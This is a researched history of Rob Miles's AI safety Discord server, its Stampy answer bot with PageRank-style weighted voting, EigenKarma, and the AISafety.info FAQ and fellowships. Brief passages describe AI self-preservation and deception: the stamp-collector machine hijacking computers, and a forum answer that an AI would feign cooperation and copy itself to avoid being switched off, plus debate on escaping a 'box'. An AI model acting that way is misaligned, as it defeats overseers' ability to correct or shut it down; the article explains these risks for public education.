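# Rob Miles's AI safety Discord server and its volunteers: a history

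## From a YouTube audience to a Discord server for patrons

Rob Miles is a British science communicator who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, the study of how to build advanced AI that reliably does what people want. Around 2020 or early 2021, he opened a Discord server for the people who paid for his work. Its members discussed AI safety and answered questions viewers had left under his videos. A volunteer group grew out of the server and writes a public FAQ about the risk of human extinction or lasting catastrophe from AI, which is now the website AISafety.info.

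Miles took a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Nottingham. As an undergraduate he became convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can act across a very wide range of problems, would probably arrive in his lifetime and would go badly by default. He began a doctorate because he thought that solving the problem meant becoming a researcher, which required a PhD. The doctorate was in AI, though not in neural networks, and he left it unfinished. The podcast host Liron Shapira (Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*) dates the departure to 2011 and presents it as a decision to work only on AI safety communication. But Miles says in the same conversation that he noticed he enjoyed explaining things, then that he seemed to be good at it, and that the idea of doing it for a living came to him "very gradually".

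Miles did much of his early explaining as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. There he talked about AI safety, which academic computer science was then mostly ignoring, and the videos did well. He had also practised on Reddit. He told Shapira that he used to spend a great deal of time in forums where strangers post questions about science or computing and whoever knows the answer tries to explain it. He doubted that anything could replace that much repetition, which taught him where people get bored or lost and which questions to expect. Members of his server would later answer strangers' questions on his behalf in much the same way.

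When Miles started his own channel, he mentioned it on Computerphile. By his recollection, people subscribed without watching anything, and the channel had a thousand subscribers before its videos had a thousand views in total. By 2021 some of his technical videos had close to a million views, according to Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him for the podcast Clearer Thinking. That episode, *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), is the main source for the server's first months.

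Miles told Greenberg that YouTube brought him no income. He lived on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and regular payments from his patrons through the website Patreon. This freed him from chasing views and let him work slowly. He wanted every video to be the best one on its subject, sometimes abandoned a video partway through, and published at irregular intervals.

### The stamp collector

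The server's bot got its name from one of the Computerphile videos. *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), an entry in TheTVDB's online catalogue of television and web series, dates the video to 17 June 2015 and lists it as eight minutes long. In it, Miles used a "deadly stamp collector" to show why it is dangerous to assume that a general artificial intelligence would resemble a human one.

The computer scientist Nick Hay described such a machine in an article called *The Stamp Collecting Device*, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* reproduces the core of it. A stamp collector with an interest in AI builds a device that will run for one year, connected to the internet, where it can send and receive packets of data. The device contains a model of the universe that can predict what will follow from any packets it sends. It then goes through every possible sequence of packets, works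 out the final state of the world that each would lead to, and counts the stamps collected in that state. Finally it sends the sequence with the highest count. Put as a formula, if *N(s)* is the number of stamps the model predicts after the sequence *s*, the device outputs

*s\** = argmax *N(s)*,

that is, the sequence for which *N* is largest.

The trouble arises because the device considers every possible sequence. Some sequences are ordinary bids in online auctions, while others amount to computer viruses that take over other people's machines and use them to get stamps. The device ranks them all by the number of stamps they produce, so a harmful sequence beats a harmless one if it produces more. Hay responds to a natural objection by pointing out that the complete design contains no check for whether this is a stupid way to collect stamps, whether the owner meant something else, or whether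 170,000 stamps would be enough. The story ends with a world full of stamps.

No real computer could go through every possible sequence of packets or predict the state of the world after each, and Hay jokes that his margin is too small for the details. This limits the example as a forecast, but it matters less for the point that being very good at finding means to an end does not give a system a reason to question the end.

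Miles's version of the story reached people well beyond Computerphile, and not everyone liked it. In a Twitter thread, Dalcol (2021) retold it as the story of an AI built to get stamps for its maker that can outbid people on eBay and ends up as a "murder machine". Dalcol found it bizarre to construct thought experiments that induce fear of AI, even to urge responsibility, and suspected that some of these beliefs could help bring about the horrible machines they describe. The complaint is about the story's effect on its audience, so one could accept it and still agree with Hay about how the device would behave.

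The story became a running joke on the server. Miles named the bot Stampy, after the stamp collector, and members approved its answers with a small picture of a stamp.

### Reasons for a server

The viewers who followed Miles from Computerphile to his own channel were an audience, and few had anything to do with one another. A patron's monthly payment does not change that, since it connects the patron only to Miles. A community needs members who interact, so that they can answer each other's questions and decide to do things together.

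Miles described the gap in similar terms to Greenberg. The channel was doing fairly well, but viewers who became interested in AI safety had no obvious next place to go. He thought many people who enjoyed his videos would have liked to do more, but they went on with their lives because nothing immediately presented itself, and what they had gained was interesting topics for dinner parties. He wanted the videos to have more influence, and a place where viewers could talk to each other seemed a way to achieve that.

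Viewers could already talk in the comments under each YouTube video, but Miles thought this was a poor place for discussion. He mainly blamed the software, which was bad at keeping track of a conversation and at threading, the grouping of replies under the remark they answer. Someone could leave a good question under a video and never get a discussion out of it. The comments themselves, he said, were not nearly as bad as they used to be.

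He chose Discord, an application for text messages, voice calls and video calls. Each community on Discord has its own space, called a server, usually built around a topic or project, as DigitalOcean's *10 Best AI Discord Servers to Join in 2025* explains. The people who run a server divide it into channels, each for conversation on one subject. They can also give members labels called roles. A role may carry permissions, and others can use it to alert everyone who has it. Miles's server, for instance, later had a channel called #editing, where a writer who wanted an answer checked could type "@reviewer" to ask for a reviewer.

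### The first hundred members

At the time of the interview, the server had about a hundred members, all of them patrons who cared enough about the videos to pay for them. This was a very small group compared with the audience for videos with close to a million views. Miles was pleased that members were having "a lot of cool AI safety conversations", learning from each other and recommending things to read. Some had split off to start projects together. The busiest activity was discussing questions that the Stampy bot fetched from the YouTube comments, which members talked over until they had an answer fit to send back.

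This is the founder's description, given to a sympathetic host, of a project he had only just begun. It is good evidence for the size of the group and his hopes for it, but weaker evidence for how well things were going, because he did not say what the joint projects were, how many people took part or whether any had produced something. The projects matter to the later history because, if Miles remembered correctly, members were organising work among themselves while the server was open only to patrons, some time before anyone was paid to work there.

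Miles hoped to admit more people gradually while keeping up "the really high quality of community norms and conversation standards". He did not say what the norms were, mention written rules or name a moderator. He said members recommended reading to one another, but did not mention a reading group with set texts and meetings. The one formal control he described was a system of weighted votes, which determined which answers the bot could post to YouTube under his name and did not apply to conversation among members.

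Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a 2023 funding appeal, credits a volunteer known as plex with more than ten years of community management and with having been "the glue holding the project together". That project is the FAQ, however, and the appeal does not call plex a moderator of the server.

### When the server began

Miles told Greenberg that he had "just recently started" the server. Clearer Thinking released the episode on 23 May 2021, but the two had recorded it earlier, since Miles said he might have opened the server to non-patrons by the time the podcast came out. It is unclear how much earlier. Miles also spoke of people visiting each other's houses "when we're through all of this", which sounds like a reference to the pandemic but barely narrows down the date.

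According to a second-hand report, the bot's code repository, the online folder that holds its code and change history, was created on 28 September 2020, almost eight months before the episode appeared. If the date is right, somebody was working on the bot by that autumn. But Miles could have written code before he invited anyone to a server, or opened a server before he thought of the bot, so the repository's date doesn't establish when the first patrons joined.

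The earliest possible date comes from a comment under *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the February 2023 announcement of a paid programme for FAQ writers. A reader asked whether two recent contests for public writing about AI safety had inspired the programme. The reply was that they had not, and that the team had been building towards its platform for three years, having started on the FAQ long before the contests. Exactly three years earlier would be February 2020, which is hard to reconcile with Miles calling the server new in an interview released in May 2021, unless the work began well before the server did. "Three years" may also be two and a half rounded up in a quick reply.

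The Manifund appeal suggests a later date. It says that plex, a volunteer, had held the project together for the last two and a half years. In a comment beneath it, Steven Kaas, who led the team of paid writers, mentions a "soft launch" announcement that the team published in October 2023. Counting back two and a half years from then gives the spring of 2021, about when the interview appeared. But this dates only plex's involvement, and the server may already have existed when plex joined.

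These dates fit together best if Miles or his helpers began the bot in the second half of 2020 and the server opened to patrons then or in the following months. "Around 2020" is a fair short description. The server itself is much less likely to have opened in early 2020, because that date comes from a round number someone gave for the platform as a whole.

### Beyond the patrons

Miles expected to open the server to non-patrons soon, perhaps before the episode was out. It is not known whether he did so that soon, or when the first non-patron joined, but later appeals for help give a latest possible date for the end of the restriction.

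In early 2022 Miles was looking for writers outside his own following. The blog Astral Codex Ten had run a thread of classified advertisements from its readers, and when it listed highlights from the thread, it reported that Miles needed volunteer writers for his "AI alignment explainer project". Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. An index of the blog's archive, under the heading *Rob Miles*, dates the item to 31 January 2022. The blog's one-line summary shows that the project wanted people who were not already paying Miles, but it does not mention Discord or Patreon, so it does not show whether they could join the server.

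At about the same time, the volunteers used question threads for beginners on the forum LessWrong to tell anyone who wanted to join the team to go to Miles's Discord and introduce themselves. In October 2025, Miles's author page on LessWrong listed threads from this series as three years old, which would date them to about 2022. That date is approximate, because the page also listed the February 2023 fellowship announcement as three years old.

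By the time of that announcement, the server was open to people who had never supported Miles on Patreon. The instructions in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* began by telling applicants to join "Rob Miles's Discord", go to the #editing channel and sign up to the team, and did not require them to be patrons. The restriction therefore ended between the recording of the interview and February 2023, probably in the first half of that period if the invitations on LessWrong date from 2022. People could now join because they wanted to write, even if they had never been part of Miles's audience.

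## How the Stampy bot decided which answers to post

Miles's videos drew more questions than he had time to answer well, so the Stampy bot let his patrons answer for him. The patrons had, as he put it, "varying levels of expertise", and their replies would appear semi-officially on YouTube. He therefore wanted some assurance that an answer was good before the bot posted it.

Miles described the procedure to Greenberg on Clearer Thinking. Every few hours, the bot took a question from the YouTube comments and posted it in a channel on the server. Once members had agreed on an answer, someone gave the bot the text to post. Other members then read it and reacted with a stamp if they thought it was good enough to send. Once the stamps added up to enough, the bot posted the answer as a reply to the original YouTube comment.

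A stamp's value depended on the score of the member who placed it, and that score depended on the stamps other people had placed on the member's own answers. Miles reasoned that people who wrote answers worth sending should have more say in which other answers were sent.

With weighted stamps, members could approve an answer that Miles had never seen. If every member had one equal vote, two new members would count for as much as two who had written dozens of good answers. *Improving on the Karma System*, a 2021 proposal for changing how LessWrong readers rate posts, also argues that readers who skim and vote on everything end up with most of the influence, because they cast far more votes than readers who think about each post first. Having a moderator approve each answer would avoid both problems, but someone would have to read every answer, and Miles had built the bot because he lacked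 the time.

### Scores that depend on other scores

Under this definition, nobody's score can be worked out before everyone else's, but a computer can find all the scores at once, as a pupil can find two unknowns from two equations. Greenberg compared the definition to PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages, in which a link counts for more when it comes from a page that has many links from highly ranked pages. Miles agreed that this was exactly the idea. He put the stamps into a matrix, a grid of numbers that stands for a set of linear equations, and solved it with NumPy, a code library for numerical work. He fixed his own score at 1 as "ground truth".

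Miles described the equations only in words, so the formula below is an illustration of how such a system can work and may differ from his code. Let *s(i)* be the score of member *i*, and let *w(j, i)* be the share of member *j*'s stamps that went to answers by *i*. Then, for everyone except Miles,

*s(i)* = *g* × Σ *w(j, i)* × *s(j)*,

where the sum runs over all members *j*, and *g* is a number that sets how much approval survives each step from one person to the next. Here *g* is 0.9, so a tenth is lost at every step.

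Suppose Miles gives 60% of his stamps to A and 40% to B. A splits stamps equally between B and C, and B splits them equally between A and C. That gives three equations:

A = 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × B)

B = 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × A)

C = 0.9 × (0.5 × A + 0.5 × B)

Substituting the equation for B into the one for A gives A ≈ 0.88, so B ≈ 0.76 and C ≈ 0.74. C scores almost as high as B, even though Miles has never stamped anything C wrote, because two people he approves of both approve of C.

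Two more members, D and E, stamp only each other. Their equations are D = 0.9 × E and E = 0.9 × D, so D = 0.81 × D, which means both scores are zero. Members score only if a chain of stamps leads from Miles to them, so D and E would still score nothing however many stamps they exchanged.

Suppose the bot needs stamps worth 1.5 in total. (Miles gave the threshold only as "a certain number".) Stamps from A and B add up to 1.64, so the bot posts the answer. Stamps from B and C add up to 1.49, so the bot waits for another stamp. Stamps from D and E add nothing. Under equal voting, all three pairs would have counted the same.

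### Whether Miles's score had to be fixed

Miles told Greenberg he was not sure that fixing his own score was strictly necessary. In this model it is, as long as *g* is below 1. If the computer worked out his score like everyone else's, the total of all the scores could be at most nine tenths of itself, because each member passes on at most nine tenths of their own score. Since scores can't be negative, the total would have to be zero. Every member would then have a score of zero, and the bot would never post anything.

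Setting *g* to exactly 1 removes that problem, but the equations for D and E then reduce to D = E. That is true whether both scores are zero or a million, so the equations have no single solution.

His doubt makes more sense given that PageRank starts every page with a small amount of rank and doesn't need any page's rank to be fixed. If all six people, including Miles, start with a score of 0.1 and add whatever they receive through stamps, the equations have a solution, but D and E come out on top with a score of 1 each. C has 0.34, A has 0.27, B has 0.26, and Miles, whom nobody stamped, has 0.1. Fixing his score is only one way to make the equations solvable, but it also stops strangers from voting themselves to the top. Miles's own reason was simply that he wanted the scores to reflect his idea of a good response "because it's my YouTube channel".

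The developers of LessWrong had run into the same difficulty. One of them, Habryka, had experimented with a voting system called eigenkarma, also modelled on PageRank. In a 2019 note that *Improving on the Karma System* reproduces, he asked whether new users should have any voting power. If they have none, a site loses much of the value of voting, which is an easy way for newcomers to take part. But giving everyone a little power lifted D and E to the top in the example. In the version with Miles's score fixed, newcomers' stamps have no effect until somebody with a score stamps one of their answers. This is probably less of a problem on a server of about a hundred people, where a newcomer can get noticed by joining the discussion of a question, than on a large public forum.

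Habryka also worried that scores would change for no visible reason. If Miles started giving more of his stamps to B, A's score would fall even though nobody had taken a stamp away from A. Habryka thought this would make points a weaker reward for good writing.

### Collusion and agreement with Miles

The system is more vulnerable to cliques than the worked example suggests. D and E score zero only until somebody with a nonzero score stamps one of them. If C stamps an answer by D, and has never stamped anyone else, all the approval C can pass on goes to D. D and E then pass it back and forth, losing only a tenth each time. D's score rises to about 3.49 and E's to about 3.14, each more than three times Miles's score. D alone could then push any answer past the threshold of 1.5.

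Miles's code may have guarded against this, and a guard is not hard to add. If nobody, including Miles, could pass more than half of their score to any one person, D would end up with about 0.37 and E with about 0.17. Still, the example shows that outsiders need only one careless stamp and a friend, rather than the support of Miles or many members.

Collusion was also the main objection when LessWrong's developers first discussed eigenkarma in public. One critic predicted that it would fail as PageRank had, because people can game it by working together and communities are excellent at that. Others found this baffling, since Google had far outperformed its competitors with PageRank. The critic answered that Google had long since replaced it with a secret, constantly changing method and had many people watching for manipulation. The best reply was that a forum can adjust its rules too, and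 that it faces fewer attackers than Google does, and they have less to gain.

That reply seems right for the Stampy bot. The members were paying supporters of Rob Miles, whose name was on the answers, and a successful plot could achieve nothing more than a bad reply under a YouTube video. The reply would be less convincing if scores helped decide who got money or a job.

The system rewarded agreement with Miles, as he intended. An accurate answer that he thought was badly put might gain its writer little influence, while members who shared his taste would gain more and pass it on to others with the same taste. That is reasonable for replies sent in his name, but it would be a poor way to find out who understands AI safety best, since several high-scoring members who approve the same answer may all owe their scores to his opinion.

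Members also had to write answers to gain influence over how answers were judged, so someone who was good at spotting mistakes in other people's drafts but never wrote an answer would have had no weight. *Improving on the Karma System* proposes to separate the two abilities. Readers would rate posts out of five stars, and moderators would carefully review a sample the site picked. Readers whose ratings were close to the moderator's would gain weight, those whose ratings were far off would lose it, and writing posts would earn none. Good judges who don't write would then have a say, though the moderators' taste would replace Miles's.

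### EigenKarma

In February 2023 Henrik Karlsson announced a more ambitious version of the idea in a post, *EigenKarma*. Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development had built the prototype, and Karlsson referred prospective users to plex, the volunteer who also kept the FAQ project running. In the comments, a team member said that EigenKarma had evolved from a system with a single score per person. The comment did not name that system, but it was very probably the one on Miles's server. An online proposal for a network to vet AI safety researchers describes the code on his Discord as a basic EigenKarma system that others could build on, and Karlsson's post repeats the proposal's main example almost word for word.

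EigenKarma's main change was to drop the overall score. Each user had a personal "trust graph", a map of whom they had upvoted, whom those people had upvoted, and so on. A person's karma therefore depended on who was looking. In the example above, this means fixing the viewer's score at 1 instead of Miles's. If A is the viewer, B scores 0.45 and C about 0.65, while Miles scores 0 because neither A nor anyone A trusts has stamped him. D and E still rate each other highly, but this doesn't affect the scores seen by anyone who has never approved of either.

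Karlsson hoped people would use these graphs for much more than approving answers. A forum could show each reader the posts that people they trusted had liked, and a Discord server could give privileges to anyone its core team trusted. In the example he shared with the earlier proposal, grantmakers could start from a group of researchers they respected and see which applicants scored highly with that group. They could also notice that somebody had worked for two years without impressing anyone they trusted. He added that this would not replace checking applicants properly.

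One reader of the post objected that upvoting someone's writing is different from trusting their votes, and said he often disagreed with the tastes of writers he enjoyed. A team member replied that the team thought about this a lot, and that in his experience people who share poor information tend to produce it too. The objection is weaker for stamps on the Stampy bot's answers, because a stamp had one clear meaning, while an upvote may mean that a post was funny or that the reader agrees with it. Another reader did not want his approval of somebody's articles on mathematics to count as indirect support for Buddhism. The developers were experimenting with different "flavors" of upvote for different skills, but had not decided whether this made the system too complicated.

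The amount people write also distorts the result. If a reader upvoted 20 of a prolific author's 200 posts and all five posts by an author who writes rarely, EigenKarma would give the prolific author four times as much trust. Averaging per post doesn't solve this, because an author with 50 good posts out of 50 would get the same score as one with five out of five, despite having a better record. One commenter suggested limiting how many upvotes from one user to another could count, much like the cap that limits D and E.

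Several people expected personal scores to create cliques whose members saw only what their own side liked. Karlsson replied that the word "filter" had given the wrong impression, and that the system would mostly sort information and help people judge it for themselves. But few readers reach the bottom of a long list, so ranking a post low can hide it nearly as well as removing it. The team had a better answer for communities that wanted a shared view, which was to rank everything from the perspective of the founder or moderators. They already ran "a sister version" that did this on at least one Discord server, and said it reduced the risk that a rush of newcomers would quickly change a forum's culture. This is close to what Miles had built, except that his system used him in place of a trusted group.

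The stamps on Miles's own server had meanwhile gained a second use. When the FAQ team invited applications for its paid fellowship that same month, *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* listed giving "great feedback to other writers" among the selection criteria, and said that "our EigenKarma system" would partly measure it. Anyone who had received useful comments on a draft could give the commenter a stamp. This partly solved the problem of good judges who don't write, since people could now earn stamps by improving other people's work. But applicants could stamp one another while competing for a few paid places, so they could benefit from trading stamps or withholding them. The team limited this risk by making the score only part of how it judged feedback, and by also considering the quality of applicants' own writing and their other help with the project.

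Outside the server, the developers were testing EigenKarma with Superlinear Prizes, Apart Research and a few other communities. The linear algebra still needed work to handle large numbers of users, and the lead developer was looking for $75,000 to return to the project full-time for a year. One reader opened a prediction market on whether LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum would start using EigenKarma by 2025. A later online commenter, who had been meaning to improve EigenKarma for a year, described it as a "basically abandoned" attempt to use this kind of trust algorithm in practice.

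## From answering comments to writing a public FAQ

An answer the Stampy bot posted under one of Miles's videos helped the viewer who had asked and perhaps a few others who scrolled down that far. If someone asked the same question under another video, members had to remember the old reply or write a new one. Conversations on the server were just as hard to reuse, because new messages in a Discord channel soon push older ones out of sight.

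The volunteers began to collect answers in one public place, where they could keep improving them. They came to call this work distillation, which means rewriting technical or scattered material as a short, clear explanation. The team's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* describes the job as summarising key ideas from across the field and linking to relevant resources.

A conversation from about autumn 2022 shows how this differs from discussion. In *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, a thread that the volunteers ran on LessWrong, a reader asked why people building AI couldn't just pull the plug if something went wrong. Someone replied that an intelligent agent would try to stop them, since it could not achieve its goal while switched off. The reader objected that an AI can do only what its programmers put into it, so they would have to be incompetent to give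 it a way to avoid being switched off. The answerer addressed this underlying misunderstanding by explaining that deep learning systems learn their behaviour, in ways developers don't fully control, rather than having it written in. The reader then asked whether the AI would electrocute anyone who reached for the wire. The answerer thought it more likely to feign cooperation until it could copy itself to other computers, and added that no AI of the time could plan that far ahead.

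A FAQ writer has to answer many readers in one text, without hearing their objections first. A FAQ answer takes longer to write than a chat reply, but anyone can link to it, and a correction helps every later reader. The writer still needs to know which objections to expect, so talking to newcomers remained useful after the volunteers had a better place to keep their answers.

### The wiki and the interactive FAQ

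By January 2022 the volunteers had Stampy's Wiki, a site where contributors could write and organise questions and answers, so they no longer depended on YouTube viewers for questions. They were also working on an interactive FAQ to make the material easier to find and read.

The team thought most FAQs were either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. Theirs opened with a few example questions. When a reader expanded one, related questions appeared, so readers could follow what they were curious about. It also had semantic search, which compares the meaning of a query with the stored questions, so newcomers could find an answer even if they phrased the question differently from the editor. Readers who found nothing could request a new answer, much as viewers had once left questions for the bot to collect.

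Besides answers to beginners' questions, the project kept pages such as an overview of what each AI safety organisation was working on and an index of relevant videos. The team wanted one link they could send both to curious strangers and to people looking for a way into the field.

### Recruiting writers

In January 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 209* highlighted the call for writers, which a volunteer had first posted in the blog's classified thread. The notice was for readers who wanted to help with AI alignment but lacked the time or skills to become researchers. The volunteer explained that writers needed very little experience, because people who didn't know any answers could still write questions.

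The advertisement also helps to date the server's opening to non-patrons. In it, the volunteer offered anyone who wanted to help an invitation to "the Patron Discord where we're working". By then, people could evidently join by offering work instead of money, although they had to ask by email and the server was still called the Patron Discord. It is not known how many people joined this way.

### Question threads

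The team got a steadier supply of questions from LessWrong. In early June 2022 Aryeh Englander opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* there. He had been reading a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and had several questions he was reluctant to ask because he disliked conflict, found Yudkowsky intimidating and didn't want to look uninformed. He hoped the thread could double as a FAQ, so he encouraged people to post questions they had heard from others. He pointed out that this also let people ask basic questions without revealing whether the questions were their own.

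One participant asked why people assume that an AGI would be a utility maximiser, a system that always acts to get the highest possible score on some measure. Commenters argued at length about whether humans, countries or the United Nations behave like this, and whether they would achieve more if they did. A contributor to the FAQ then added the question to Stampy, but narrowed it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the contributor thought that a weak AGI might well not maximise anything.

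The volunteers adopted Englander's format, with his permission, and planned a thread every month. They told participants that questions and answers might go into the FAQ and asked them to post only if they were happy with that. Answerers could link to an existing FAQ answer, or write a little more than the question required so that their reply would also cover similar questions. The volunteers did not yet want people to share the site widely, and were looking for editors to help get it to that stage.

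The threads supplied material for a FAQ, but some replies were unreliable, and copying one directly could have presented one person's recollection as the project's answer. In the autumn 2022 thread, a reader asked why people had given up on "boxing" an AI, or keeping it cut off from the outside world. One commenter answered from memory that the community had mostly stopped discussing the idea after Yudkowsky twice won a role-playing game in which he played an AI talking its way out, and that nobody was now asking AI companies to try it. Another commenter disputed this, writing that most people agreed a box would not hold a very capable AI for long, but had not agreed that boxing was useless, since it might gain months or even years.

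Other disagreements were about substance. The volunteers also ran their threads on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. robertskmiles (2022), in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]* invited questions there on 1 November 2022, under Miles's username. A participant, Geoffrey Miller, doubted that aligning an AI with one person would make it easy to align AI with everybody. Miles replied that a single person is already a mess of conflicting wants, so most of the difficulty is present even with one person. Miller guessed that solving the one-person case would solve less than a fifth of the problem, because many people would happily use AI to harm others. An editor could not settle this by consulting Miles, who was a party to the dispute, and a fair answer would have to include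 both views.

The team also used the threads to test its existing answers. A reader of *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [April]*, the April 2023 thread, found it remarkable that the people most worried about advanced AI so rarely described how it would destroy the world. One reply, evidently from the FAQ team, asked for help improving an answer to this common question, and asked whether it had gaps that could be filled without giving bad actors useful information. A computational physicist in the same discussion found one popular scenario, tiny robots that kill everyone, unconvincing because nobody has invented them and designing them would take a lot of experimentation.

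Threads from before November 2022 can be dated only roughly. The volunteers' first one came after Englander's. In the November thread on LessWrong, a reader mentioned asking "last month" for quick sources on AI policy. That question appears in the thread with the conversation about pulling the plug, so that thread is probably from September or October. In July 2023, leillustrations and Stampy (2023), in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [July 2023]*, were still inviting questions on the EA Forum. Their thread scored 12 points there, against 75 for the one Miles had posted in November. Points are a crude measure, but readers seem to have been less interested by then.

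In 2022 the organisers attributed the FAQ to "Rob Miles' volunteer team". By April 2023 they had shortened this to "Rob Miles' team", and the first paid fellowship came between the two. The change fits the arrival of paid writers, but it is not much evidence that members had stopped seeing the group as purely voluntary. The person who advertised for unpaid writers in January 2022 had also called it "Rob Miles's team", and the organisers of a later thread in 2023 were still asking for volunteer developers.

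### A name for serious readers

The volunteers had named the FAQ after the bot, and they kept up the joke. In the threads, they introduced Stampy as there to help everyone learn about "stamp maximization", which they corrected to "AGI Safety", and added in a footnote that they called Stampy "he" because they had asked him. Fans of the stamp collector video would understand the joke, but a civil servant or an AI researcher who had never seen it would find a cartoonish character explaining how humanity might die out.

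By the autumn 2022 thread, the volunteers had heard that Stampy would not be "serious enough for serious people", and they thought this was probably right. They started on a more professional design, or "skin", for the same site. In November, in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]* on LessWrong, they presented the result as Alignment.Wiki and said they would probably move again, to AISafety.info. They had moved by the following spring.

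The project kept the Stampy character after it moved to AISafety.info. In April 2023 the organisers were still calling the website his "professional-looking face", as though Stampy were the main project. *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations 2*, an update from later that spring or after, instead introduced its writers as the distillers of the AI Safety Info website and called Stampy the site's "more playful clone". Keeping both versions took little extra work, since they could use the same answers, and the volunteers did not have to choose between Miles's fans and the new readers they hoped to attract. But newcomers now had to work out that Stampy, Alignment.Wiki and AISafety.info were the same thing, and there is no evidence on whether the more sober version won over anyone whom the cartoon would have put off.

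### A trial with students

The volunteers also hoped that people would learn about AI safety by writing for the FAQ. Four students from EA NTNU, the effective altruism group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tried this while the interactive FAQ was still a prototype. All were very new to AI, and each spent three hours a week for six weeks answering questions on Stampy's Wiki.

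The students reported that learning this way was more engaging, and that it was more effective because they put more into it. The group concluded that anybody willing to learn could do the same. This is a lot to conclude from four people who had chosen to join an effective altruism group, judged their own progress and had no comparison group. The whole group met in person for weekly working sessions, so the students may have enjoyed the company as much as the task. The group also published its results in a call for others to run the project, with help from plex, who was offering invitations to the server and introductory calls.

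The trial more clearly helped the programmers, who thought of new features when they saw how people used the system. It was not designed to test whether beginners write good answers, which is what matters to FAQ readers.

### From draft to publication

By February 2023 the volunteers had a procedure for checking such drafts. A newcomer who wanted to write the answer about pulling the plug, for example, would sign up in the #editing channel and then read two pages of guidance for editors. They could also join a weekly onboarding call to ask how everything worked, and write in a virtual office with other contributors.

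Newcomers wrote their answers in shared documents. Anyone, including newcomers, could suggest changes to any answer. Writers could ask for direct access to the documents they were working on, but they had to earn permission to edit everything.

After finishing a draft, the writer would type "@feedback" in the channel to alert people who had offered to comment. Anyone could volunteer, including other beginners. A commenter might point out that the draft explained why an AI would resist being switched off, but not why its programmers couldn't simply leave that behaviour out. After revising the draft, the writer would type "@reviewer" to have the answer put into review on the site.

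Reviewers, rather than stamps, determined whether an FAQ answer was ready. A separate check made sense because a mistake in the FAQ could mislead everyone who followed a link to it, rather than the few people who read a YouTube reply. The team did not explain in its public instructions how someone became a reviewer or what happened when two reviewers disagreed. Answers were evidently harder to finish than to start, since the site had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft in October 2023, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*.

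The volunteers also drew on other people's writing. One contributor asked someone who had published a list of common questions and answers about AI safety whether the project could include them, perhaps with changes.

### Who did what

The fullest account of the division of labour comes from the 2023 funding appeal on Manifund. The applicants were seeking money, so they had reason to present the team as well organised, and some of the roles they listed were only plans. Miles, for instance, "will be" the quality control manager. The appeal does not specify how many answers he had already checked himself.

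Steven Kaas led the writers and editors, so he was closer than Miles to the daily work on the text. By then the group had five to ten people working remotely, some of them paid. Kaas was also developing ways to make sure their answers were accurate and engaging.

Other evidence fits the appeal's description of plex as the "glue". Besides helping the Norwegian students, plex answered many of the questions in the November 2022 thread. When a reader suggested a form for people who wanted to ask anonymously, plex offered to handle the questions next time unless somebody else would, and the organisers of a later thread did provide a form. Work like this keeps volunteers coming back, though little of it is visible in a finished FAQ.

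Volunteer programmers built the site. In February 2023 they had the core working but wanted more developers to add missing features. The appeal later that year named Chris Canal, who had experience managing software projects, to lead the developers and study how visitors used the site. The developers still worked in their free time, although some of the writers were now paid.

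## Paid fellows, grants and the community since 2023

Most people who worked on the FAQ were volunteers who did as much or as little as they liked. In 2023 the project also began paying distillation fellows to write and edit answers for three months. Fellows were contractors, so their pay stopped when the fellowship ended unless the team raised more money and chose them again. The project seems to have had no permanent staff at that point. In its appeal on Manifund later that year, the team said that with enough money it might hire software developers and a chief executive to direct them.

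### The first fellowship

The first fellowship began when Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a funder of work on existential risk, approached the team and agreed to pay for up to five fellows. Each would edit full-time for three months, working with Miles and the other fellows, and receive $2,500 a month, or a little over $14 an hour for a 40-hour week.

Applicants had to work on the FAQ unpaid before the team chose the fellows. After the announcement in February, they had until 6 March to write new answers or improve old ones and list their work on a form. According to *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the team looked for good writing and feedback and creative ways of developing the site, and gave credit for helping other applicants get started.

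In March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Miles $54,962 for additional fellows (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). A three-month place cost $7,500, so the grant was enough for seven more fellows, though the team may have kept some of it for the second fellowship.

### The June write-a-thon

In early June, as the first fellowship was ending, the AISafety.info team announced a second, from 3 July to 2 October 2023, with the same pay and at least five places. This time the team would choose fellows mainly by their work in a write-a-thon on 16–18 June, which it organised with Apart Research, a group that runs research hackathons. The team also offered prizes of $1,000, $600, $300 and $100 for the best four entries, and $200 for a serious entry picked at random.

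The event had its own channel on Miles's server, #distillation-write-a-thon, where participants could discuss their drafts or arrange calls. Each person picked a question that nobody else had claimed and wrote a few paragraphs with links to further reading. They could start from a draft by a language model if they said so and took responsibility for anything the model had made up. Others suggested changes, but each answer had one main author, who had the final say during the event. Most answers would not be published that weekend, so participants did not have to get them through the site's usual review.

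According to the instructions from AISafety.info, the organisers planned to use rankings to judge how much people had helped with other entries. On the submission form, each main author would rank the people who had helped most with their answers. Fellowship applicants would also rank the participants they most wanted to work with. Someone could therefore apply without having written an answer, if other people had found them helpful. Friends could have ranked each other highly, much as members could trade stamps, but the organisers could compare the rankings with the comments on the drafts.

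Trying people out on real work shows whether they can explain a technical idea in four paragraphs and how they react when a stranger says they got something wrong, which a CV does not. It let people without a relevant degree or job compete on the quality of their answers. Applicants could find out whether they liked the work before committing to three months of it, and the FAQ gained drafts from people the team did not hire.

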